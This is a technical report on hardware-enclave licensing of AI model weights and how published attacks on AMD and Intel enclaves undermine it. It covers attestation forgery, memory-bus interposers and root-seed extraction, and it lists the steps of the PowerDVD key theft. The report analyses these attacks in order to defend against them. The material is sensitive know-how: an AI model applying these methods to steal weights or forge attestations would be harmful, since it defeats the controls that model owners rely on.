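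Suppose the hospital's model runs on the main processor and has three layers of 4, 16 and 8 megabytes. An observer would see the program read 4 megabytes, then 16, then 8, and could work out the number and size of the layers. The values of the weights would stay hidden, because the program reads every weight whatever its value. A program that skipped zeros to save time would reveal which weights are zero. Language models also look up each input token in a table, so an address can reveal a word of the prompt, which matters more to the user than to the model's owner.

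A thief therefore learns part of the architecture, which is useful only together with the weights. If the model runs on a GPU, less leaks, because the weights stay in the GPU's own memory once loaded. Asad and colleagues place such side channels outside SEV-SNP's threat model, although AMD has added defences against several of them. The owner can also write the program so that it reads the same memory addresses for every input.

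### Flaws that AMD has patched

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several recent attacks on SEV-SNP. The ones below need control of the server's ordinary software but no equipment.

| Attack | Weakness | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | A faulty processor instruction | Return part of a running virtual machine to an earlier state |
| EntrySign (2025) | Insecure cryptography in the microcode update system | Load their own microcode |
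| RMPocalypse (2025) | A gap in coordination while the chip sets up its record of who owns which memory | Control the record's starting contents |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host control over how data moves inside the chip at start-up | Bypass SEV-SNP's protections |
| StackWarp (2026) | Poor coordination between two threads that share a core | Corrupt data or divert the program |

AMD answered these attacks with firmware and microcode updates that carry higher version numbers. The attestation report contains those numbers, so the owner's broker can refuse the hospital's server until the hospital installs the update.

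BadAML, a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues, is harder to handle this way. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs. The launch measurement does not cover the tables. A malicious host can therefore insert code into the protected machine's operating system without changing the measurement, and the broker would send the weights key to what looks like the approved program. Shen and Qin recommend stricter separation inside the virtual machine. For a licensed model, the owner builds the virtual machine and is therefore responsible for adding this separation.

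### The root secret of AMD's Milan chips

Refusing old firmware works only if a machine running it can't falsely report that it runs the new version. Machines could do this on the first generations of AMD's protected virtual machines, because one fixed key signed the attestations for every firmware version. An attacker could install old firmware, break it, extract the key and sign a report that named the latest version.

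SEV-SNP, which first appeared on AMD's Milan server chips, derives a different key for each version. Every chip has a root seed in its fuses. In simplified form, the chip derives a chain of seeds from it:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Here v is the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255, and H is a hash function. The chip gives firmware of version v only the seed sᵥ, which determines the attestation key. Suppose version 10 has a flaw and version 11 fixes it. An attacker who breaks version 10 gets s₁₀ and can compute s₉ by hashing it, but computing s₁₁ would require reversing the hash. The owner can therefore require version 11 and ignore the flaw in version 10. But anyone who learns the root seed can compute the key for every version, including versions that AMD has not released.

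In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed how to extract the root seed from Milan chips with software alone. The first part of their attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the AMD Secure Processor, the small separate processor that signs attestations. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware and nothing checks the result after decryption, so someone who can interfere with the decryption key can change what the processor runs. The second part, BadFuse, recovers the seed by writing to the chip's security fuses. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading the seed, but not from writing to these fuses. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to recover the seed. One writes to the fuses that hold it, and the other changes separate fuses that determine whose signed firmware the chip accepts.

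The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the mainboard, which the server's remote-management controller allows. An ordinary system administrator at a hospital has both. The researchers tested the attack on an EPYC 7413 processor and published their code. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues had already extracted seeds from three generations of AMD chips by disturbing the voltage. The new attack differs mainly in that it doesn't require opening the server or the skill needed for voltage attacks.

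#### Why the update did not help

AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number. The flaw remains because the code that loads the firmware is a permanent part of the chip, and a Milan chip still accepts the old firmware. AMD relied on the chain of seeds to make a downgrade harmless, since the attacker would get only an old version's key. BadFuse defeats this protection by starting from the old firmware and recovering the seed at the top of the chain. That seed is in fuses, so AMD can't replace it with an update.

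Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy in January 2026, and AMD published a security brief about it in May. AMD replied that it saw no need to act on BadFuse, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw already disclosed. BadFuse does depend on MilanLaunchy, but AMD's reply doesn't address the problem. Attackers can still use the old flaw on any Milan server they control, and the defence that made it harmless has failed.

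AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin tested BadFuse only on Milan. An owner can't rely on a version number to show that a Milan server is safe, so it is sensible to refuse licences for all Milan servers.

### Why the same data looks the same

The physical attacks of 2025 share a cause. Server enclaves encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and the ciphertext of a block depends on three things:

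c = E(K, a, m)

K is the memory key, a is the block's address and m is the data in it. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose the hospital's program uses one address to record whether the current scan shows pneumonia. Real ciphertexts are longer than the ones in this example.

| Scan | Data at the address | Ciphertext an observer sees |
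|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 7C19 |
| Second | No | E402 |
| Third | Yes | 7C19 |

An observer without the key can see that the first and third results match. If they also know that the first patient had pneumonia, they know the third result. At a different address, "yes" would produce a different ciphertext, so the observer would have to start again there.

Keys can leak in the same way. Some signing programs repeatedly use a few bits of the secret key to pick a value from a small table. An observer who has matched each table entry to its ciphertext can see which entry the program picked and learn those bits.

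Weights are harder to recover by this kind of matching because a 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. An attacker would do better to recover the key that decrypts the weights. Still, ciphertext has leaked information other than keys. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights through ciphertext, and Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal (2025), which stole the inputs to a protected neural network.

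On AMD's older chips, the hypervisor can read the ciphertext, so this attack needs no equipment. AMD added a feature called ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 chips. The feature prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it doesn't protect ciphertext on the wires between the processor and the memory.

#### The stronger encryption in consumer SGX

SGX on personal computers had a better design. It included a number n that changed with every write:

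c = E(K, a, n, m)

In the example, the third ciphertext would then differ from the first, so the observer would learn nothing from comparing them. The design also detected memory that someone had altered or replaced with an older copy.

Intel's SGX first appeared in personal computers to stop users from building devices that could extract copyrighted material such as high-definition video, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025). The film company distrusted the user who owned the machine, and a model's owner is in a very similar position when a recipient runs the model on its own hardware.

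The extra numbers and checks take up space and time, and consumer SGX could protect only a small amount of memory. Goodin puts the maximum at 256 megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues put it at 512 megabytes in *TEE.fail* and say that Intel changed the design so that SGX on servers could protect a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Goodin reports that the stronger encryption would have severely reduced performance at that size. Intel also stopped offering SGX on consumer processors, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor*. Enclaves thus became large enough for language models by giving up the protection that matters most against someone who owns the machine.

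### Devices between the processor and the memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the mainboard. The module keeps working, but all signals between it and the processor pass through the interposer.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device does | Redirects memory addresses | Reads ciphertext | Reads ciphertext |
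| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Enclaves affected | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to protected memory | SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Reported cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

#### Battering RAM

Battering RAM builds on BadRAM, a 2024 attack. A memory module contains a small chip that gives the server the module's size. BadRAM changed that information so that the module appeared twice its real size. Two addresses then led to the same place in memory, and the attacker could use one to reach data that the enclave protected under the other. AMD responded by adding a check for such duplicate addresses when the server starts, and the attestation report shows whether the check has run.

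The same researchers then built an interposer that behaves normally during this check and starts redirecting addresses afterwards (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt protected memory or replace it with an old encrypted copy, which the processor accepts because the ciphertext is still valid for that address. Intel says that on SGX the researchers could read and write protected memory at will.

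A program that reserves 100 uses at a time counts them in protected memory and checks the hardware counter only when it needs another block. If an attacker could restore an earlier copy of the memory that holds the count, the program would allow the same 100 uses again, and the hardware counter would not record the repeated uses. Battering RAM allows an attacker to restore old memory, although no researcher in this work attacked a licence this way. Checking the hardware counter before every scan would make this attack harder.

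KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the board costs less than 50 euros. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers published all the information needed to build it and confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness. Intel recommends an integrity mode that adds protection against this kind of redirection, but only its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have it. The attack was on third-generation Xeons, so the mode doesn't help anyone who already owns the affected machines.

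#### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap uses an interposer to record the ciphertext that passes between the processor and the memory, without altering it. The researchers matched repeated blocks of ciphertext to recover the key that signs SGX attestations. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000.

TEE.fail extends the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring instruments. One version fits into a 17-inch briefcase. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to place the enclave's data on the module with the interposer and to synchronize the program with the recording. Goodin reports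 that the attack takes three minutes, after which the attacker can remove the device.

On Intel's chips, SGX and TDX attestations both ultimately depend on a key that one Intel-signed enclave holds in main memory. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key by watching a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date. They could then use it to sign attestations for programs running outside any enclave, even on another maker's processor. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

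TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, which stays inside the AMD Secure Processor. On Zen 5 chips, it recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine. It did so even though OpenSSL's code was designed so that its timing would not reveal the key, and ciphertext hiding was meant to prevent the hypervisor from watching that code. This suggests that an attacker might take a licensed model's weights key, or the temporary private key, directly from the program's memory without forging an attestation.

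Chuang and colleagues demonstrated such a direct theft on an Intel machine by taking an enclave's private key from memory. They used it to obtain the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions private. The network relies on this master key, which all its participants' enclaves share. A model's owner who wraps one weights key for many recipients similarly relies on a shared key.

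### What TEE.fail showed about GPUs

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs while running programs without any protection. They tested dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX, with a notebook-hosting system and a chat interface for a language model. They forged the CPU's attestation with the Intel key they had extracted, and presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer.

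This worked because an NVIDIA attestation proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists, but does not identify the virtual machine using it. Normally the program in the CPU enclave ties the two together, since it sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU and checks what is at the other end. If the attacker has forged the CPU's attestation, no approved program performs that check, so the researchers did not need a GPU of their own.

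The researchers extracted no key from the GPU and did not read its memory, which on NVIDIA's data-centre chips is in the same package as the processor and has no slot for an interposer. But their test showed that a confidential GPU gives the owner no assurance independent of the CPU, because the weights pass through the CPU enclave on their way to the GPU and the broker releases their key based on the CPU's attestation. If the GPU performed the key exchange itself, as in the first of the two designs by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the system would depend less on the CPU, but the broker would have to encrypt the key for that particular GPU.

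NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. The researchers had broken TDX, so that leaves the physical controls, which a hospital would manage itself.

### The makers' position on physical attacks

Intel and AMD say that their enclaves were never meant to withstand these attacks. Intel states that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed memory. It did not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and it took the same view of TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation. But it told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against attacks on memory removed from a server, though not against a device that works while the server runs.

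NVIDIA's position is less consistent. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list interposers on memory and on the connection to the GPU among the basic physical attacks that the design should stop, and treat only "sophisticated" physical attacks as out of scope. They call it unacceptable for the same message to produce the same ciphertext, and explain that NVIDIA varies the encryption of every message between CPU and GPU. But they leave the protection of data in the server's main memory to the CPU makers, whose encryption has the property they reject.

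Excluding physical attacks makes sense if someone with no wish to attack the machine guards it, attacks are expensive, and a full defence would cost more than it is worth.

In a large cloud data centre, a thief would have to get past guards and staff to reach a memory slot. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP's threat model distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it as the keeper of the hardware. That is reasonable for a company with thousands of customers, since a rogue employee with a password is more likely than a company-wide plan to solder devices onto servers. A hospital also guards its server against outsiders, but that doesn't protect the weights from the hospital itself, which is the party the weights' owner is worried about.

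The recipient also has a motive that a cloud company lacks, because extracting the model would save it the licence fees. It can do this in private, and Goodin points out that people who attack servers they operate do not need to hide their equipment. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the recipient already has and an intruder would first have to gain.

Physical attacks on memory no longer need specialised and expensive equipment. Within about six years the reported cost of monitoring a memory bus fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, which puts it within reach of the person with a soldering iron in RAND's scheme. Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model. They are right that AMD never promised to stop these attacks, but a licensor needs protection against them.

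The makers' best argument is the one Intel gave Goodin, that full protection against physical attacks on memory would involve significant trade-offs in what a server costs to own and run. The history of consumer SGX supports this, since nobody has shown how to extend its protection to a terabyte of memory at an acceptable speed. Most cloud customers would probably not pay for full protection. A licensor needs less, because a few hundred megabytes of strongly protected memory would hold the attestation key, the weights key and the use count. An attacker could still alter the rest of the program's memory, but would lose the easiest target. The makers have not offered a product with this smaller protected memory in any of their statements.

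In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) says enclaves separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. If physical attacks are excluded, whoever runs the chip has to provide part of its security, so those two roles are no longer separate. Many buyers seem not to realise this, and HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose descriptions of enclaves were confusing, misleading or false. NVIDIA claimed protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, and Anthropic wrote that enclaves include protections against physical attacks. Such statements have some basis, since memory encryption does stop a thief who removes a memory module from reading it elsewhere.

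### Defences that remain

No update can repair the memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said new microcode can't change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Software can hide some repetitions. Goodin describes a proposal from the TEE.fail researchers to place a 64-bit counter, starting from a random value, beside every 64 bits of data, so that each block keeps changing even if the data does not. This doubles the memory required, so a 140-gigabyte model would need 280 gigabytes. An owner could use the counters only for the weights key and other small secrets. They would not protect the enclave that holds Intel's attestation key, because only Intel can rewrite that enclave's program.

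Most other proposals try to establish who has the machine. AMD lets cloud providers use an attestation key that identifies the provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let the owner of a server certify that it belongs to them. *TEE Anchor* does the same for chips from several makers. An organisation signs the identifiers of its processors, and anyone who checks an attestation can also check that signature, which adds about 5 milliseconds. After WireTap, Secret Network restricted its network to a list of known machines and stopped admitting new ones.

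These measures stop strangers from passing off a compromised machine in their basement as one in a data centre. They also limit how a stolen attestation key can be used. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a broker that reads the chip identifier from the certificate will not mistake the attacker's machine for another. But the measures do not protect against the hospital itself, because they only prove that the hospital holds its server, which the model's owner already knew.

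The owner can still choose better hardware by refusing Milan chips and servers with DDR4 memory, and by requiring Intel's integrity mode where it exists. That would stop MilanLaunchy and Battering RAM as published, but not TEE.fail, which works on current processors with current memory. To stop TEE.fail, the owner has to keep the recipient away from the memory slots, either by having a company it trusts host the server or by supplying a sealed machine that erases its keys when someone opens it. Cirrascale says its Gemini server shuts down if anyone tampers with it. If that works as described, the case provides physical protection that the chip makers have declined to provide.

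## What one broken device costs the owner

Suppose the owner has licensed its diagnostic model to 200 hospitals, and one breaks the enclave in its server. The owner's loss depends on whether that hospital can read one enclave's memory, forge attestations for one chip, or use a flaw that every chip of that generation shares.

### Three kinds of break

A hospital that can read its enclave's memory needs only the weights key, which is at most 32 bytes long, and it may not need to read the whole key. In *SGX.Fail*, a study of how SGX attacks affected real products, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues calculated an AES key after reading only part of the data that the cipher derives from it.

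The decrypted weights run on any suitable machine, so they are no longer bound to the customer's hardware. The counter in the enclave still works, but it counts only the scans that go through the enclave. The owner may see a customer using 300 of its 1,000 monthly scans and have no reason to suspect that it is running more elsewhere.

If the hospital has a chip's attestation key, it can run a program that saves the weights to disk and sign a report that identifies that program as the approved one running in an enclave. Pogorelec notes that Weight Custody Manifest has the same limit, because a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key. Chip binding doesn't help the owner, since the forged report names the licensed chip. The unapproved program can also report any number of uses and renew its lease on time.

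Chip binding limits what else the stolen key can unlock. The key works only for models licensed to that chip, including any that the hospital later licenses from other owners. Under platform binding, the hospital could use the key to get models it had never licensed, or sell the key to someone else who would.

Each AMD Milan chip has its own root seed, so extracting one seed doesn't let an attacker forge reports for other chips. But all Milan chips share the flaw behind the published attack, so any recipient with a Milan server can repeat the attack on it. Intel's design may depend more on a single secret. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* describes research, based partly on Intel's patents, indicating that a "Global Wrapping Key" in the processor's circuitry encrypts the keys in each chip's fuses. A researcher named Ermolov extracted the encrypted fuse keys but couldn't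 decrypt them because he didn't have the wrapping key.

| What breaks | Binding | Use count | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enclave's memory | The copied weights run anywhere | Correct, but misses uses outside the enclave | Their enclaves still work, but hold the same weights |
| One chip's attestation key | The broker sends keys to programs outside any enclave | The attacker can report any number | As above; other models licensed to that chip are exposed too |
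| A chip generation | No machine of that type can prove what it runs | Unreliable on all of them | Honest recipients need new servers, or the owner has to trust them |

### Why models are a hard case

If someone breaks an enclave that a bank rents, the attacker gets that bank's data, but other customers' data stays secret in other enclaves. But all 200 hospitals hold the same weights, so the owner's secret is only as safe as the least secure of their servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, makes the same point about networks of enclaves. Adding operators makes it easier to catch a wrong result, because one honest operator can report it, but each additional operator that holds a secret is another single point of failure.

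The blockchain Secret Network took this risk by having all its enclaves share a 32-byte seed as their master key. In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues set up a server with a known flaw, joined the network and extracted the seed. The network's developers estimated that about 4% of its registered machines were potentially vulnerable, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website at SGX.Fail, but the attack needed only one. The network switched to a new seed to protect later transactions, but anyone who had the old seed could still decrypt the earlier ones.

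Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to use many separate keys instead of one master key. This would have helped Secret Network, where each key could have protected different data. It helps a model's owner much less, because every hospital's file would contain the same weights even if the owner encrypted each one with a different key.

If the owner discovers the theft and withdraws the licence, the enclave stops working, but the stolen copy still runs without a counter or a lease, and no later update can change that.

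If each of the 200 hospitals pays $50,000 a year for a licence, a hospital that steals the model and keeps the copy to itself saves $50,000 a year, and the owner loses the same amount. If the copy spreads, the owner's full $10 million a year is at risk, though most hospitals would probably keep paying because they want updates, support and a model they can lawfully use on patients.

### The chance of at least one leak

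If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of getting the weights out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 200 recipients with a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Recipients | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the risk of any leak below 10% with 200 recipients, the owner would need each recipient's chance of a leak to be below about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. If each recipient has a 1% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak over a three-year licence is 99.8%.

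The hospitals' chances of extracting the weights are correlated, because many hospitals will have the same kind of chip. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a practical attack on that chip, that each hospital then has a 10% chance of using it successfully, and that no hospital can succeed without it. Each hospital's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak is only about 10%, because there can be no leak unless the attack is published. If it is published, about 20 hospitals get the weights.

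If the 1% estimate is right, a shared flaw therefore makes a leak less likely than the formula suggests, but it also makes the estimate hard to check. If the hospitals' risks were independent, all 200 would get through the period without a leak only 13% of the time, so a clean record would suggest that the true risk was lower than 1%. The owner would learn very little from a clean record with the shared flaw, because it would happen 90% of the time.

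Recipients also differ in how much they want the weights and how well they can attack. If four of the 200 each have a 50% chance of causing a leak and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak rises to 94%. Choosing recipients carefully may therefore reduce the risk more than small improvements to every server.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray

The closest precedent is Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films. Its copy protection, AACS2, replaced an earlier system that had failed. *Full AACSess*, a talk for the German hacker association CCC, recounts how the licensing body revoked the earlier system's leaked keys while people kept extracting new ones from software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware. The body kept the AACS2 specification confidential and required stronger security. The only licensed player for personal computers, CyberLink's PowerDVD, needed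 an Intel processor with SGX.

PowerDVD worked much like attested key release. The program came without AACS2 keys. An enclave on the customer's computer sent an attestation to CyberLink's server, received the keys and sealed them for later use. Van Schaik and colleagues obtained the keys as follows:

1. They used Foreshadow to extract an attestation key from an Intel processor with outdated microcode.
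2. They took CyberLink's key-download program out of its enclave and ran it as ordinary software.
3. They signed a false attestation saying that the program was running in a genuine enclave.
4. CyberLink's server accepted the attestation and sent the keys.
5. They added support for AACS2 to the free video player VLC and played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

Intel had already released a fix for Foreshadow, and its attestation service reported that the machine was out of date. CyberLink accepted the machine anyway, because refusing such machines would have locked out many paying customers. SGX fixes reached users through mainboard makers, and people often had to install the updates by hand. In a survey of six manufacturers and six serious flaws, van Schaik and colleagues found that updates took about 52 days after a flaw became public to cover half of the manufacturers'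 products.

Meanwhile, Intel had removed SGX from its consumer processors. In January 2022, gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* reported that Intel's datasheets listed the feature as deprecated on 11th- and 12th-generation desktop chips. Intel confirms that Ultra HD discs with copy protection can't play on 11th-generation or newer Core processors. A CyberLink moderator explained in October 2021 that the film licence required hardware protection and that SGX was the only kind available. CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* tells customers to keep using 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check that a Windows or driver update still supports SGX before installing it.

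The researchers published their attack in late 2022, about a year after CyberLink's announcement, so it didn't cause Intel's decision. But the outcome was awkward for the film industry, because the researchers could play a disc on a computer without SGX, while someone who had bought the same disc and a new Intel computer could not.

#### What carries over to models

An attacker could get a model's key with the same forged attestation. Like CyberLink, the owner would also have to choose between security and paying customers. Hospitals have administrators who can install updates, and an owner with 200 customers can insist on updates more easily than a company with a large consumer market. But an update can't fix a Milan server, so the owner must either trust it or make the hospital buy a replacement.

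Honest recipients also depend on the chip maker's plans. If a hospital licenses a model for ten years and the maker drops the enclave design after five, the model may not run on a replacement server. The hospital could ask for a contract that requires the owner to support new hardware or offer an online service instead.

Delaying a leak helps a model owner more than a film company, because a newer model can replace a general-purpose one within months, while people still buy films that are decades old. If a model's commercial value halves every six months, a leak after 18 months exposes an eighth of its original value. An enclave that holds for a year could therefore protect most of the revenue.

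This doesn't apply to every model. A diagnostic model that has passed a long regulatory review may stay in use for years. If the owner restricted a model because it could help someone cause harm, falling prices don't reduce that danger, since the leaked copy remains just as capable.

### Which remedies work against the recipient

| Remedy | Does it help when the recipient is the attacker? |
|---|---|
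| Revoking the chip | It blocks new keys and later versions, but doesn't affect a decrypted copy |
| Marking each copy | It may deter a leak and can identify the source afterwards |
| Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor | Only if someone other than the recipient houses the machine |
| Sealed cabinet | Against physical attacks, if it erases the keys in time |
| Neutral host | Yes, if the host also controls the firmware |

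#### Revoking chips

Intel and the owner's key broker can both refuse a chip once they know someone has extracted its key. The TEE.fail researchers had built a bot that used a genuine Intel key to produce false attestations. In November 2025 Intel revoked that key and asked everyone who checks attestations to download the new revocation list. It warned that a checking tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would still accept the forgeries. A key broker with an old list would also accept them.

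Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers had published their work. A hospital that has extracted its own key has a strong incentive to keep that secret, so no one else may know which key to revoke.

When a generation of chips has been broken, the owner may have to act before the chip maker does. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says the first step of the Milan attack is not possible on modern firmware. An owner who relied on this bulletin would keep accepting servers that can still load the old firmware.

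#### Marking each copy

Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that PowerDVD give each small group of customers its own keys. AACS 2.1 includes traitor tracing, a way to identify which key someone used to make a pirated copy. The licensing body could then revoke that key so it wouldn't open future discs.

A model's owner could similarly mark each hospital's copy by making small changes to its weights. Eight bits would be enough to give 200 copies different marks, though a reliable mark needs many more bits in case the thief damages some. If a copy appeared online, the owner could read the mark, identify the hospital and sue. The owner could also refuse to license the next version to that hospital.

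The owner needs access to the leaked weights to read such a mark. If someone offers the stolen model only as an online service, secret question-and-answer pairs like those in OML 1.0, with a different set for each hospital, would work better as a mark. Neither mark helps if the hospital uses the copy privately.

Two hospitals could also average the weights that differ between their copies, which may blur both marks. Retraining the model could blur a mark too. A mark shows whose copy leaked, but not whether the hospital leaked it or an intruder stole it.

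Marking each copy also means the owner can no longer send everyone the same encrypted file, and 200 separate files of 140 gigabytes come to 28 terabytes. Changing only one layer would let the owner send the rest as a shared file, but would also show colluding hospitals which layer holds the marks. The owner of a medical model would also have to check that the changes don't affect its readings.

Despite these weaknesses, marking is the only one of these remedies that can still help the owner after the weights have leaked. It works mainly by deterrence, so it is more effective with hospitals, which have reputations and assets to lose, than with a foreign state or a company about to close.

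#### Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

Proof of Cloud is the title of Rezabek and colleagues' paper and the name of an alliance that registers machines by matching chip identifiers with physical locations. Alliance members have to see each machine, and a majority must approve the entry. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the first registration ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies. According to the Ritual survey, only this witnessing stage is in operation. The alliance plans to adopt Rezabek and colleagues' method and eventually to monitor machines continuously.

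In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation certifies its own chips and needs no alliance. The certificate identifies the chip rather than its attestation key because that key changes with firmware updates. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects that its chip has been broken, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Neither method protects the owner from a hospital that houses its own server, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes from its threat model attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. Both methods become useful if the hospital rents space in someone else's data centre, because the hosting company can vouch for the licensed chip and the broker can refuse any chip the company hasn't certified. Google offers something similar for its cloud. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, anyone can look up an Intel TDX machine's identifier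 in a public register to check whether the machine belongs to Google.

#### Sealed cabinets

A hospital that has to keep the server on its premises could accept having it in a cabinet the hospital isn't allowed to open. The cabinet has to erase the keys as soon as someone breaks in. With a seal that only shows damage afterwards, such as the tamper-evident radio tags that the Proof of Cloud alliance uses, the owner would discover the theft too late to prevent it.

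The owner also has to know that nobody broke the chip before the machine was sealed. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod raised the problem that an attacker could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before installation and use it later. Elod asked whether inspection, a lock and some official reset would be enough, and got no reply there. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting SGX when a machine enters service, and the Ritual survey explains that a reset gives the machine a new identity, so a broker can reject attestations under the old one. A reset can't replace the root seed in an AMD chip, so the owner of an AMD server would do better to buy the processor new and deliver the machine already sealed.

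A cabinet doesn't stop software attacks. The Milan attack works through the server's remote-management controller, so the owner would have to lock the hospital out of the controller too. The hospital would then have a machine it could neither open nor fully administer, and a faulty sensor could erase the keys during a working day.

#### A neutral host

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes enclaves that check secret source code. It recommends housing them with a third party that has no reason to attack either side, such as a cloud provider, because a party with a motive to cheat should not have physical access to the machine.

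For the hospital's model, the host would have to control the firmware and hypervisor as well as the building, because the hospital could otherwise attack a Milan server remotely. If the host controlled all three, the hospital would need to bribe an employee or find a flaw it could exploit through the model's normal interface. Blockchain networks moved in this direction after the 2025 attacks. The Ritual survey found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to.

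A government can still force a host to cooperate. The survey notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The survey also speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root keys, which a government could demand. A neutral host therefore protects the owner against a hospital much better than against the government of the country where the server is located.

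With a hosted model, the hospital gives up part of what it wanted from a local copy. Its scans leave the building, though an enclave can hide them from the host, and the hospital needs a connection to have them read. If the law only requires data to stay in the country, a domestic host may be acceptable. A ship without a connection can't use a hosted model, so its owner has to rely on a sealed machine or accept the risk of a leak.

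## What hardware-enforced licences cannot control

Even if nobody can break the hospital's enclave, and its counter and lease always work, the hospital still receives the model's answers in readable form. It can train another model on them, pass them on, or use them for something the licence forbids. Online services have the same weakness, and Hanzlik and colleagues claim only that MLCapsule reveals no more about a model than an online service would.

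### Learning a model from its answers

In the OML framework of Cheng and colleagues, a model's owner approves each input. Cheng and colleagues prove three theorems relevant to extraction, which means training a substitute model on the original model's answers.

Under Theorem 1, no scheme gives perfect protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved queries. If the model accepts only a finite number of different inputs, the attacker can request the answer to each one, store the answers in a table, and then use the table in place of the model without permission.

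Theorem 2 is more encouraging. It assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled file came from. Cheng and colleagues argue that, with this and unforgeable signatures, an attacker could neither forge a permission nor remove the permission check from the model. But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who leaves the check alone and trains a substitute model on approved answers, and a perfect enclave has the same gap.

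Theorem 3 covers that attacker. Suppose the model returns a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of pneumonia. The attacker collects N approved answers to random inputs, then searches a family of candidate models for the one that fits them best. If

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

then

Pr[ E[(ĥ(x) − M(x))²] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

so with enough answers the attacker very probably gets a close substitute. The symbols mean the following:

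- M(x) is the original model's answer to input x, and ĥ(x) is the substitute's answer.
- E is the average over inputs from the same source as the attacker's.
- ε is the average squared error that the attacker will accept. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1.
- δ is the largest acceptable chance that the substitute misses this accuracy.
- d is the pseudo-dimension of the family of candidates, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of scores above and below some set of thresholds.
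- C is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give.

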